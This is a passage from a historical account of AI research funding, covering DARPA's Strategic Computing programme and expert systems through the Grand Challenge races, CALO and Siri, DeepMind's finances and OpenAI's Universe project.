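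The cost of upkeep would reduce those savings. Whenever DEC introduced a new VAX, somebody had to check whether to add it to the list of exceptions in this rule and every similar one. Middlesex University reports that XCON needed expensive rewriting to keep working. John McCarthy called expert systems in general "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one obsolete. DEC could afford the upkeep because it had so many similar orders, but a company with a few hundred a year might never have got its money back.

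XCON was a tool, since DEC's staff still built the computers, but at first they could not tell it to place a part differently. McDermott later added rules that let it accept such instructions and arrange the other parts to fit.

### DARPA's general expert system

Expert systems were slow to build because programmers had to get knowledge from specialists and start again for each new subject. The 475 rules in MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections, took 20 person-years to produce.

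However, MYCIN's designers had kept the medical rules separate from the "inference engine", the part of the program that applied them. Removing the rules left a "shell" called EMYCIN, which a programmer could fill with rules about another subject. DARPA wanted a much more powerful shell that could serve the driverless vehicle, the pilot's aid and the naval planner, and hoped it would eventually run 30,000 rules at 12,000 a second. Saul Amarel, who became head of DARPA's computing office in 1985, thought a "generic expert system" was a contradiction in terms, since an expert is always an expert in something.

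DARPA asked for proposals in February 1984 and received fifty. Ronald Ohlander, who managed its AI research, chose a California start-up called Teknowledge to build the shell for $1.8 million. Lynn Conway insisted on a second contractor, so he added another start-up nearby, IntelliCorp, for $1.3 million. Edward Feigenbaum had helped found Teknowledge and sat on IntelliCorp's board. IntelliCorp had first sold a program for planning gene-cloning experiments, and was running out of money when it released its first shell, KEE, in 1983.

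IntelliCorp promised to extend KEE so that, on any subject, it could compare hypothetical situations, plan its own work, take shortcuts and explain its conclusions. Researchers had worked on each of these abilities separately, but nobody had combined them in one program. Teknowledge's shell, ABE, was supposed to let separately written programs work together, even if they were in different languages.

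Neither company got the parts to work together. IntelliCorp's research leader, Richard Fikes, left in October 1987, and the remaining researchers each worked on their own part of the problem. Some of their work improved later versions of KEE. Teknowledge delivered ABE late and without some of the abilities it had promised. The navy's contractors used ABE for a prototype that simulated campaigns, but Teknowledge could not sell it commercially. The company's chief scientist, Frederick Hayes-Roth, concluded that for the time being developers themselves would have to supply the intelligence needed to combine such parts.

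Better management might have produced a more useful shell, but not one that could do what DARPA wanted. A shell supplied the method of reasoning, but somebody still had to write the rules. In 1992 Hayes-Roth wrote that the field had no theory of how to organise knowledge so that a rule-based system could grow and remain understandable. *ARPA and SCI* points out that computers later became far faster than DARPA had hoped, but this did not rescue expert systems.

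Both companies went back to designing systems for one customer at a time. Such systems still had a market, and the National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use.

### Cyc

Companies also paid for an attempt to build a more general system. In 1984 the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started Cyc at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a Texas research consortium that American computer and electronics firms had set up in response to competition from Japan. Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. If someone described a rusty car to a program for diagnosing skin diseases, it might conclude that the car had measles.

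IntelliCorp and Teknowledge supplied reasoning software and left other people to add the knowledge. Lenat's staff concentrated on writing down, in a logical language, the ordinary facts that specialists take for granted, such as that people who die stay dead.

Cyc had a great many of these facts, and some contradicted each other. For example, vampires do not exist, but Dracula is a vampire. The staff had to divide the facts into separate contexts and specify how the contexts were related. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn mostly by reading, but people were still writing most of the entries by hand when the project moved to a new company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. MCC had supported Cyc for about ten years, much longer than DARPA supported its two shells, so funders' impatience does not fully explain why general systems fell short.

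### The squeeze of 1986–1987

Strategic Computing lost funding well before DARPA decided to cut AI. In December 1985 President Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which required automatic cuts in federal spending. The Defense Department had to absorb half of an $11.7 billion cut in a financial year that had already begun. Reagan exempted military personnel and the Strategic Defense Initiative, so other defence programmes lost more. Between January and July 1986 the combined budget of DARPA's computing offices fell 31 per cent, from $244.5 million to $169.4 million.

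DARPA's leaders also had other priorities. In 1987 the agency spent $100 million on an experimental aerospace plane, almost as much as Strategic Computing received. The table compares Strategic Computing's originally planned funding with its actual funding, in millions of dollars, using figures from Roland and Shiman.

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Money available |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 95 | 68 |
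| 1986 | 150 | 104 |
| 1987 | about 150 | 102 |
| 1988 | about 150 | 132 |

Over these four years the programme received about three-quarters of the funding DARPA had planned. Much of the 1985 shortfall came from moving research on gallium arsenide chips to the Strategic Defense Initiative.

In the cuts of 1986, Strategic Computing's AI research lost 8 per cent of its budget, but its funding had more than recovered a year later. Funding for research on computer design fell further, by over a third, from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million. As a result, some of the applications, including the driverless vehicle and the naval systems, did not get the expected parallel computers.

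Federal spending on AI, not counting Strategic Computing, rose from $57 million in 1984 to $165 million in 1987, according to the National Research Council. With Strategic Computing, the 1987 total was $257 million, but that figure appears to count the whole programme as AI, including its chips and computers.

### Swimmers and surfers

Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist at New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in the autumn of 1987. He thought Strategic Computing was like a swimmer who picks a destination and struggles towards it whatever the current. He wanted DARPA to act more like a surfer, watching for technology that was already gathering speed and funding it.

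His argument started from the size of DARPA's budget. An IBM official had told him that the company spent a billion dollars a year just to keep up with Japan in mainframe computers. Government programmes were a "drop in the bucket" by comparison, so DARPA could achieve much only where a small sum would have a large effect.

Schwartz believed that AI was possible in principle. But computers were still too slow for it, and methods that worked on small problems failed on large ones. He thought the field needed new ideas, which a crash programme could not produce. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which would fail however hard anyone beat the rowers. In a 1987 encyclopedia article, he argued that expert systems relied on clever programming for particular jobs and had revealed no general principles of intelligence. The experience of Teknowledge and IntelliCorp supports this view.

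But his approach risked ending funding too early, because progress is often hard to see until somebody has paid for several years of unpromising work. DARPA dropped speech recognition in 1976 because it seemed to be making too little progress. Within three years, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and MIT found that the sounds of speech were much easier to analyse than they had believed.

On his first trip to the West Coast, Schwartz sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while each research leader stood at the other and had fifteen minutes or less to justify their funding. Fikes called it "Kafkaesque". At Carnegie Mellon, researchers showed him three years of measured progress in speech, driving and language, and he told them he saw no new ideas. George Heilmeier had also demanded results in the 1970s, but Schwartz was harder to satisfy because he wanted new ideas as well as steady improvement.

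Between 1987 and 1989 the computing office's budget for AI and robotics fell by about a third, to just under $31 million. Schwartz cut funding for expert systems from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million by 1990 and told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp not to expect more money for their shells. He also ended funding for the Autonomous Land Vehicle.

Schwartz raised the budget for speech recognition, which had standard tests and was improving on them. He also gave more to Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, partly because of Takeo Kanade's reputation, started new work on neural networks and machine learning, and kept supporting the army's planning system. He cut one agent and spared another, and did much the same with tools. He based these decisions on whether a technology was progressing and who was working on it, with no evident preference between advisory tools and autonomous agents.

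The commercial market was weakening at the same time. Several firms had sold expensive computers designed to run LISP, the main programming language of AI. Cheaper workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could soon run LISP too, and the market for LISP machines collapsed. Investors had also expected the new AI companies to release products faster than they did.

Not all funders retreated during the "AI winter". The National Research Council reports that DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, but agencies outside the Defense Department raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million. The federal total hardly changed. Robert Simpson, a DARPA programme manager, kept arguing for AI. He collected more than eighty examples of AI systems in use or in prototype, and said he could fund the field for a decade for the price of one bomber.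 He did not persuade Schwartz, but Craig Fields, a senior DARPA official, restored much of the basic AI budget for 1991.

### What worked by 1993

Strategic Computing's four main areas of AI had very different results.

| Area | What DARPA hoped for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Recognise 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, in moderate noise | Working by the end of the programme |
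| Language | Understand questions and reports in ordinary English | Beat the 1983 targets for vocabulary and errors |
| Vision | Carry out reconnaissance in changing surroundings by 1993 | DARPA had dropped this goal by 1987 |
| Expert systems | A shell for any subject, running 30,000 rules | No general shell, but better systems for single jobs |

Speech recognition improved quickly. In January 1986 a Carnegie Mellon system could recognise 250 words of continuous speech from any speaker. A year or so later it could recognise 1,000 words with 95 per cent accuracy, though processing took ten times as long as the speech itself.

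The researchers had divided spoken English into 48 sounds, plus silence. The program used statistical models called hidden Markov models to estimate which sound had probably produced each stretch of a recording. It used a second set of statistics to estimate which words were likely to come next to each other. For example, "right" and "write" sound the same, but people say "turn right" far more often than "turn write", so the program could choose between them without using their meanings.

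DARPA's annual tests deserve some of the credit. Groups that DARPA did not fund, such as AT&T and Cambridge University, also took part. The National Research Council found that the tests spread the best methods quickly but may have discouraged people from trying other approaches.

Language research also produced programs that people could use. Bolt, Beranek and Newman built a system with a 4,500-word vocabulary that answered questions for naval staff. New York University and the System Development Corporation built another that read the navy's reports of broken equipment, starting with air compressors. Both systems worked on restricted subjects, which limited what a sentence could mean.

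More computing power helped computer vision much less. Machines could process images, but researchers had no methods for interpreting them as quickly and accurately as people do. This held back the driverless vehicle more than the advisory systems. Optimism had been high after David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) proposed a way to build a description of a scene from edges, shading and texture. Roland and Shiman judge that optimism was lower in the early 1990s than a decade before.

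### From thinking machines to fast arithmetic

Schwartz most wanted to back parallel computers. DARPA had supported several as machines for running AI, including the Connection Machine from Thinking Machines. By 1987 Stephen Squires had realised that they could also do scientific calculations, and his new goal was a computer that could do a trillion of these a second.

Scientists wanted faster computers for weather forecasting and physics, and the Department of Energy, NASA and the National Security Agency needed them too. In 1983 only three American universities had owned a supercomputer. In 1989 Squires drafted a plan for a second phase of Strategic Computing that moved "machine intelligence" from its own layer into "software". DARPA never released the plan. Fields, by then the agency's director, stopped mentioning Strategic Computing by name in his testimony to Congress.

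For fiscal 1992 the White House asked Congress for $638 million for high-performance computing across the government, $149 million more than the year before. Strategic Computing ended on 30 June 1993, and Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed". They think the programme probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme. In their view, it produced useful parts but not the thinking machine it had asked Congress to fund.

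### Did the technology decide?

The contrast between speech and vision is the best evidence for Roland and Shiman's view that the programme went where the technology allowed. The same agency funded both through the same upheavals and badly wanted both to succeed. Vision fell furthest short, even though it had the programme's most prominent application. Expert systems also support their view, because two companies and a private consortium tried different ways to make them general and none succeeded.

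Managers' choices mattered more in turning research into products. DARPA would not let Teknowledge use its second contract to translate ABE from LISP into C, a more widely used programming language. General Motors, one of the company's main investors, was insisting on C, and Kahn had promised in 1983 that the programme would support it. Teknowledge eventually paid for the translation another way. DARPA's refusal made ABE harder to sell, though it can't explain the product's technical shortcomings.

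The Pilot's Associate is a stronger case. A presidential commission had urged DARPA to develop more products for military use, and after Lockheed's successful demonstration in March 1988, the agency told the air force to stop experimenting and produce something it could soon install in an existing aircraft. Carl Lizza, the project's manager, recalled that the team lost the freedom to "explore, create, postulate, and fail". Lockheed's engineers chose safer software. The final version, in June 1992, met its official goals, but Lizza considered its cockpit displays far from intelligent. The technical gaps he described elsewhere were real, but DARPA no longer gave the team time to close them.

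Budget cuts may also have contributed to the programme's limited results, and some insiders blamed them. This explanation is more convincing for computer design than for AI, which lost little funding in 1986. Vision and general expert systems were in trouble before Schwartz arrived.

Technical progress only partly explains DARPA's final change of direction. Parallel computers were advancing quickly, but so was speech recognition, and DARPA did not rebuild its programme around speech. Fast numerical computing also had the support of several other agencies and of Senator Al Gore, who sponsored the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991.

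## 1994–2010: driverless vehicles and a learning office assistant

After Strategic Computing, DARPA spent most of the 1990s on separate AI problems, such as planning and vision, and avoided large systems that combined them. The decade's best-known argument about tools and agents was over software for ordinary computer users. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory wanted programs that would act on users' behalf, while Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland wanted displays that would help users do tasks themselves.

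### The Maes–Shneiderman dispute

*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the authors' debates at two conferences early that year. Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", his name for interfaces in which users point at things on a screen, see the result within a tenth of a second and can undo it. One of his examples displayed 4,700 young offenders in Maryland as dots, placed by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and many dots were far above that limit. Some dots formed yellow streaks that looked like a bug, but clicking on them showed groups of young people whom the police had brought in on the same day, in the same county, for drug possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone would have thought to program an agent to look for that.

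Maes replied that the web was too big and changed too fast for people to keep track of it themselves, so they would have to delegate, just as drivers leave repairs to a mechanic. Her group's Kasbah system let people hand over the sale of second-hand goods to a software agent. A seller could tell the agent to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9 and take up to two months, and it would then haggle by itself. Most of Maes's other "agents" were tools that left the choice to the user. Letizia read ahead on the web and pointed out pages its user might like, and Firefly recommended entertainment.

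The two agreed on more than the billing suggested. Maes said that agents needed good interfaces and that users must be able to bypass them. Shneiderman accepted automation "below the table" if the results stayed predictable. They differed about mistakes. Maes had chosen jobs in which mistakes would do little harm, because she thought an agent that was always right would be very hard to build. Shneiderman worried about who would take responsibility for them. When someone asked about cockpits, he said that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off in an emergency. The Pilot's Associate had faced the same problem.

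Sponsorship doesn't explain the disagreement between Maes and Shneiderman well. Maes held a professorship named after Sony, advised Apple and Hughes, and had founded a company to sell Firefly. Shneiderman's laboratory worked with IBM, the National Library of Medicine and Maryland's juvenile justice department. But he had also advised or lectured to Apple, and the organisers of the 1997 CHI conference chose an Apple researcher to referee the pair's second debate. Public agencies with large collections of records had an obvious use for Shneiderman's displays, so money probably helped him continue. He had been making much the same case for 20 years, though, and there is little sign that a sponsor decided which side either of them took.

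### Congress sets a target

Congress tried to steer the armed services more directly. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001 became law on 30 October 2000, according to the U.S. Code (2016). Its text, in the U.S. Congress's *HR 5408*, set two goals for "unmanned, remotely controlled technology":

- By 2010, a third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" would be unmanned.
- By 2015, the same would be true of "one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles".

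The definitions made both goals narrower than they sound. The deep strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft that could get through working air defences. The ground goal covered only vehicles that the army bought through the Future Combat System programme. Congress also counted a vehicle as unmanned if it was "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or remotely controlled". The services could therefore have met both targets with remotely controlled aircraft and vehicles, without any autonomous agents.

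Congress reserved $100 million of DARPA's budget for demonstrations and demanded a report, but set no penalty for missing the goals.

The air force and navy were already interested in combat drones. In October 2003 the Pentagon formed a joint programme with DARPA, as GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* records. It lasted less than three years. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-2a, RDT&E Project Justification* (2006) announced its termination and the transfer of $1.83 billion in planned funding elsewhere. According to the military.com article *who killed the killer drone redux* (2006), the navy took over what was left, and the air force turned to a vaguely defined long-range strike project that would probably include crewed aircraft.

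The defence review that ended the joint programme still called for about 45 per cent of the future long-range strike force to be unmanned, as Weatherington (2006) told an industry audience in *Unmanned Combat Air Systems*. A few months after the cancellation, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed requiring anyone developing a new crewed system to certify first that an unmanned one could not do the job, according to the text quoted in the military.com article *senators love robots* (2006).

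The 2010 target was missed completely. An inventory in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012) lists two navy combat drones of the new kind, both marked "Demonstration Only".

Yet the number of unmanned aircraft rose from 167 in 2002 to nearly 7,500 in 2010. The House Intelligence Committee reported that they made up a third of all military aircraft. Lawfare quoted figures of 7,494 drones and 10,767 crewed aircraft, which put the share at 41 per cent. Either share met Congress's goal of one third, but Congress had not asked for aircraft to be counted this way. More than 70 per cent of the drones were Ravens, a small scout aircraft, and crewed aircraft still received 92 per cent of the money for buying aircraft.

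The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan explain this growth better than the act does. The Congressional Research Service reports that commanders wanted almost unlimited numbers of drones to watch for people hiding among civilians, and could use urgent funds to bypass normal purchasing. More satellite capacity also made remote flying practical. In 1996 the Pentagon opposed a congressional plan to arm the Predator drone, but American forces later used armed Predators in both wars.

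The army also missed the ground target, FedScoop reported in 2020, though the article misdescribed the target as 30 per cent of all army vehicles. The Pentagon had cancelled the Future Combat System in 2009, which left no vehicles for the target to apply to. Soldiers did use thousands of robots in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Heritage Foundation's *The Pentagon's Robots* explains that people controlled them remotely for jobs such as disarming roadside bombs.

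Driving across a battlefield was still too hard in 2015, so the military would probably have missed the target for ground vehicles anyway. Technical difficulty is a weaker excuse for aircraft, which have few obstacles to avoid and could have had remote pilots. The combat drones had flown successfully before the air force gave them up. Congress could set a target fraction, but the Pentagon and the services decided which aircraft to keep funding.

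### Three races

In 1995 Carnegie Mellon's Navlab 5, a minivan, steered itself for about 98 per cent of a 2,850-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Two researchers on board worked the accelerator and brake, so the minivan was only partly an agent.

In 2003 DARPA announced its next test, the Grand Challenge, a desert race for vehicles that drove themselves with nobody on board or controlling them remotely. Each team received the route as a list of coordinates shortly before the start. The main account here is *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020), by Ron Brachman, Dave Gunning and Murray Burke, all former DARPA managers.

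| Race | Course | Prizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | 142 miles of the Mojave Desert | $1 million | Nobody got farther than nine miles |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 132 miles of desert in Nevada | $2 million | Five vehicles finished; Stanford's Stanley won |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | About 60 miles of streets, with traffic | $2 million, $1 million and $500,000 | Six finished; Carnegie Mellon's Boss won, ahead of Stanford and Virginia Tech |

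Five vehicles finished in 2005, four of them within DARPA's ten-hour limit. Brachman and colleagues give the number of finishers as four in one place and six in another, but Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, correctly gives five in the same article.

Stanley was a Volkswagen Touareg with five laser scanners, a camera and radar. The lasers measured the ground accurately, but only for a short distance ahead, which limited how fast the car could safely go. The camera could see farther, but its software had no fixed idea of what a desert road looked like. Stanley solved this by learning as it drove:

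1. The lasers found a patch of ground just ahead that was flat enough to drive on.
2. The software located the same patch in the camera's picture and noted its colours.
3. It searched the rest of the picture for similar colours, to find safe ground beyond the lasers' range.
4. If the way was clear, the car could speed up. If not, it slowed to a speed at which the lasers alone gave enough warning.

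Stanley's software continuously relearned what the road looked like as the surface and the light changed. The programmers of the Autonomous Land Vehicle had written assumptions about the road's appearance in advance, and these could fail when the light changed. Learned terrain detection mainly let Stanley drive faster, and that speed may well have decided the race, since Stanley beat Carnegie Mellon's nearest car by only about eleven minutes. Thrun's team also credited extensive testing.

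Stanley was in one respect less of an agent than the 1987 vehicle, which chose its own route across open country. Stanley followed a route that DARPA supplied in a file, and its software had no long-term planner.

### A prize or a contract?

In the 1980s, DARPA paid Martin Marietta to build a vehicle on a schedule, and the tests became easier as the deadlines approached. Offering a prize gave DARPA less reason to lower the standard. It paid nobody in 2004, although the result made the agency look foolish to some people. The next year it set a course almost as long and doubled the prize.

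The prizes for all three races came to $5.5 million. Martin Marietta's first contract for the Autonomous Land Vehicle was worth nearly twice as much, at $10.6 million, without adjusting for inflation. The races cost more than the prize money, though, because DARPA also had to organise them and gave eleven teams up to $1 million each in advance for the Urban Challenge. Universities, sponsors and volunteers covered much of the rest. A prize therefore suits people who can find other money and is of little use to a researcher who needs a salary for the ten years before a car can finish.

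Because of the races, DARPA also did not have to choose a method or a contractor in advance. It received 106 applications in 2004, and 195 teams entered the 2005 competition. The teams probably concentrated on the next test as much as Martin's engineers had, but this did less harm because no other laboratory was waiting to use their cars for research.

The prize explains only part of the difference. Computers, laser scanners and satellite navigation had improved greatly since 1985, when a similar prize would almost certainly have gone unclaimed. Brachman and colleagues themselves point to a decade and a half of research on the separate technologies before the first race. But DARPA did control the rule against human help. A remotely driven truck counted towards Congress's target but could not win the race, so anyone who wanted the prize had to build an agent.

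### From the desert to Google

Google co-founder Larry Page attended DARPA's 2005 race. A few years later he persuaded Thrun to start Google's self-driving car project, which became Waymo. Most of the early team had taken part in DARPA's races. Chris Urmson had directed Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, Michael Montemerlo had led Stanley's software, and Anthony Levandowski had entered a motorcycle that balanced itself.

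They used the same methods at Google, whose cars also combined lasers, radar and cameras and relied on detailed maps that people had made by driving the roads beforehand. Google could pay for years of testing on public roads, which no race had required.

By the mid-1990s, a European programme called Prometheus, which had support from carmakers, had produced cars that could drive themselves on motorways. Thrun therefore overstates DARPA's role when he writes that self-driving cars "would not exist" without it. More likely, DARPA's races led Google to start when it did and with those people. The agency had spent two decades trying to develop driverless vehicles for the army. Through the races, it found engineers who could build such an agent and showed their work to a rich buyer, Google.

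### An assistant that had to learn

DARPA also returned to office software. Its director, Tony Tether, wanted computers that could reason, learn from experience and handle unfamiliar situations. He hired Brachman, an AI researcher who had worked at AT&T, to run the agency's computing office and start a programme. According to Cheney and Van Atta's *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*, Brachman consulted other researchers, who favoured one large project that would combine speech, language, planning and other abilities in a personal assistant. SRI, where Shakey had been built, led a team that submitted a 20-page proposal along these lines. Tether rejected it and told the team to concentrate on learning, so they revised the plan to require every part of the system to learn.

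The programme, called Personalized Assistant that Learns, ran from 2002 to 2009. SRI's part was CALO, the Cognitive Agent that Learns and Organizes. Adam Cheyer, CALO's chief architect, counts more than 400 researchers from over 25 universities. Press accounts usually put its cost at about $150 million over five years. Carnegie Mellon began a smaller project, RADAR, to help managers with email and meetings. The programme was big enough for Congress to threaten to cancel it, and Brachman and others had to defend it.

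CALO learned from its user's ordinary work. It predicted which emails were urgent, who should receive copies and which files to attach. Before a meeting, it collected the relevant documents and messages. During the meeting, it could transcribe the discussion and track what people had promised to do. It could also suggest the next slide for a presentation or draft the whole presentation. Users could teach it a repetitive task by demonstrating or explaining the steps, and CALO would carry it out. That made it partly an agent, though much of its work was preparing information for a person.

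DARPA tested the project every year and could stop it if the results were too poor. The first test covered the separate components. Evaluators measured how much better the combined system performed after a week of learning, and the team plotted its results against what they would have been without learning. The graphs gave DARPA a clear way to defend the programme. But a large improvement does not make an assistant useful, because one that starts badly has more room to improve than one that sorts email well on the first day. Brachman and colleagues admit that the testing was "often frustrating and sometimes counterproductive", although they think the pressure also produced new ideas.

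### What Apple and the army kept

Cheyer used CALO every day and built simpler versions of it. One, CALO Express, worked with Microsoft Office. SRI made it for DARPA's programme managers, but it never passed the certification that the agency required for its computers. The work also produced Active Ontologies, a kit for assembling an assistant by dragging and dropping components.

SRI used this kit to build a phone assistant and set up a company, Siri, with venture capital. Siri released a free iPhone app in February 2010. A few weeks later Steve Jobs called the founders and persuaded them to sell the company to Apple, which put Siri into the iPhone 4S in 2011.

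Siri lacked most of what had made CALO unusual. It did not transcribe meetings, learn office routines from demonstrations or prepare documents before anyone asked. It waited for a spoken request and matched it to one of the subjects its developers had prepared. The first app could still reserve a restaurant table or order a taxi through other companies' services. Apple left out most of these services at first and concentrated on the phone's own functions, such as messages, reminders and the calendar.

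Apple had good reasons to want something simpler. CALO could spend a week learning about one office worker, but a phone assistant had to be useful to millions of strangers on the first day. A wrongly set alarm is also easier to correct than a wrong booking. In the 1990s, Maes had similarly limited her agents to jobs in which mistakes did little harm.

The army made similar cuts to another DARPA project, Command Post of the Future, which later received part of CALO. It began in the late 1990s as a planning system with automated reasoning, speech recognition and gesture recognition. Officers and programmers dropped all three as they developed the system together. The army adopted a shared display that was much closer to Shneiderman's displays than to an agent. Officers could use it to see information from dozens of sources and drag items from each other's screens.

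Cheyer writes that today's assistants would not exist without DARPA. Thrun's tribute in the same article has nearly the same wording, including "It is hard to overstate DARPA's contributions", so the two accounts are not quite independent. Still, the link from CALO to Siri is well documented, and DARPA clearly could put hundreds of researchers to work on an assistant that learned. It had much less power over what a customer would accept. Tether had turned the team away from combining many abilities and towards learning, yet Apple's product grew out of a kit for combining components.

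## 2010–2022: what company laboratories were paid to build

Google and Apple had built products on research DARPA paid for. During the 2010s, companies also became the main funders of the most expensive research. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. They measured size by the number of parameters, the values a program adjusts as it learns.

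MIT Sloan, summarising the same study, reports that about 70 per cent of people with AI doctorates now take jobs in industry, up from 20 per cent two decades earlier. Industry hiring has risen eightfold since 2006, while the number of university research staff has stayed about the same. This suggests that companies mostly added to academic research instead of replacing it. Companies could also afford the computers, which had become too expensive for academic laboratories alone, according to *Who is leading in AI* (2023).

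The 96 per cent figure overstates companies' share of AI research as a whole, because much academic work doesn't need a giant model. But company spending has since grown greatly. A Microsoft executive testified in 2026 that the company's spending related to OpenAI alone was "upwards of $100 billion", including data centres, according to the technology news site GeekWire. By comparison, Strategic Computing cost $1 billion over ten years, not adjusted for inflation.

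### Predictions for products

Companies spent much of their AI research money on improving products they already sold, and most of these needed predictions. A search engine predicts which page someone wants, and a translation program predicts which words in another language fit a sentence. Both are tools because the user decides what to do with the result. Advertising software is closer to an agent because nobody approves each advertisement before it appears, but it makes one choice at a time and does not plan a series of actions.

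A company could see the benefit of such research quickly. Google's program BERT, for example, learned language by filling in words missing from a text. Scott (2019), Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Satya Nadella and Bill Gates in an email, *Thoughts on OpenAI*, that models like BERT had just raised Google Search's score by 10 percentage points on one of the question-answering measures Microsoft tracked. He also thought Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence were "getting scarily good".

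### What DeepMind cost

Google also paid for research that was not aimed at a product. In 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, for £400 million. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, wanted to create general-purpose intelligence, and the laboratory became famous for agents that played Atari video games and Go.

These agents learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. For a video game it works roughly like this:

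1. The agent's neural network receives the picture on the screen.
2. It chooses a move, at first more or less at random.
3. The game continues, and the training software records any change in the score.
4. The software adjusts the network to make moves that led to points more likely.
5. The agent plays on, often through tens of millions of trials.

Games suited this method because they kept score automatically and a bad move did no harm. A robot learning the same way would have been slow and might have broken something.

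The table gives DeepMind's finances in millions of pounds. The figures come from the company's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) and, for earlier years, from BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, Bloomberg's *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (2020) and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*. For 2017–2019, the cost is the turnover plus the loss, so it is approximate.

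| Year | Turnover | Profit or loss | Cost of running DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 54 | −302 | about 357 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 | about 573 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 | about 742 |
| 2020 | 826 | First profit | under 826 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 102 | 1,254 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 61 | 1,010 |

In 2021 and 2022, all of DeepMind's turnover was research fees from other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, so the profits don't show that it had found outside customers. DeepMind set the fees by adding a margin to its expenses, about 7 per cent in 2022, and would have made a profit even if nobody had used the research. If nearly all the earlier turnover also came from Alphabet, the group paid roughly £4.7 billion over the six years. In 2019, Google also waived a £1.1 billion loan that had helped to cover DeepMind's earlier losses.

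In return, Google got software that saved energy in its data centres and improved travel-time estimates on Google Maps. DeepMind also developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won an international competition in 2020. These systems make predictions for people to use, so some of the most useful products of a laboratory known for agents were tools. The accounts do not list DeepMind's spending on tools and agents separately.

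### OpenAI's first backers

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with a billion dollars pledged by technology investors. Its stated aim was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", as quoted by the journalist Jeremy Kahn in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (2019). Like ARPA's grants in the 1960s, this funding left researchers free to choose between tools and agents, and much of their early work was on agents.

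The companies that supplied OpenAI's computers had more commercial motives. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents, many from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and reported that Amazon had given OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds. In 2016 Microsoft replaced that deal with a donation of $50 million in computing over three years. In internal slides, Microsoft predicted a "halo effect" for Azure, its cloud service, and a chance to attract new developers. Microsoft was buying publicity, and a good game-playing agent could provide that just as well as a useful tool could.

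### Universe

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, software for training agents to use a computer as a person does. The agent saw the screen and controlled a virtual keyboard and mouse through a remote desktop connection, so in principle the same agent could play a game, browse the web or edit a spreadsheet without changes to those programs. *Universe* (2016), the launch announcement, gives the goal as a single agent that could use past experience to master unfamiliar tasks quickly.

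At the time, agents adapted poorly to unfamiliar situations. Scientific American (2016) quoted the researcher José Hernández-Orallo on agents that had learned to find their way through a maze: "If you change the colour of the maze, the system is completely lost." OpenAI hoped that practice on many different programs would help.

The release included 1,000 small browser games, but only 100 came with a score that an agent could learn from. Universe had no access to the games' internal data, so OpenAI trained another neural network to read the score off the screen. The release also included 80 simple web exercises, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in an imitation email program. In a more realistic task, the agent received the details of a flight and had to search for it on a recorded copy of a website, so that it wouldn't book real flights.

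The early results were mixed. After an hour of training, an agent scored 17 at Pong, on a scale from −21 to 21. People scored −11 because the game ran at four times its usual speed. On some of the web exercises, the agent had trouble finding the right actions by trial and error, but it succeeded when OpenAI had it copy recordings of people doing the same tasks.

Jack Clark (2016), then working at OpenAI, suggested in his newsletter *Import AI* that "environments and computation" had become strategically more important than fixed datasets.

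OpenAI replaced Universe in April 2018. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) explains that the researchers could not get good results from Universe. The programs kept running while the agent decided what to do, and reading the score from the screen was unreliable. The programs also ran only in real time, which made practice very slow. In OpenAI's next contest, a million steps of a game took about 18 hours, and an agent might need many millions.

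The replacement used old Sega and Atari games, which were easier to control. Practice on some levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* nearly doubled one program's performance on new levels, but the program still played far worse than people. OpenAI had given up on a general computer-using agent for the time being, but it was still working on other agents.

Andrej Karpathy, one of the researchers on the web project, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that it was "way too early" (*Andrej Karpathy*). He explained that an agent that clicks at random almost never completes a useful task, so it gets almost nothing to learn from. He thinks OpenAI needed a language model first. He was speaking with hindsight, but his explanation is consistent with the problems in the 2016 web exercises. Faster and more reliable software would have helped with the games, but an agent would still have been unlikely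 to answer an email by clicking at random.

Neither explanation involves a funder. OpenAI's researchers dropped Universe because it did not work well enough, whereas Shakey and the Autonomous Land Vehicle ended after DARPA stopped paying for them.

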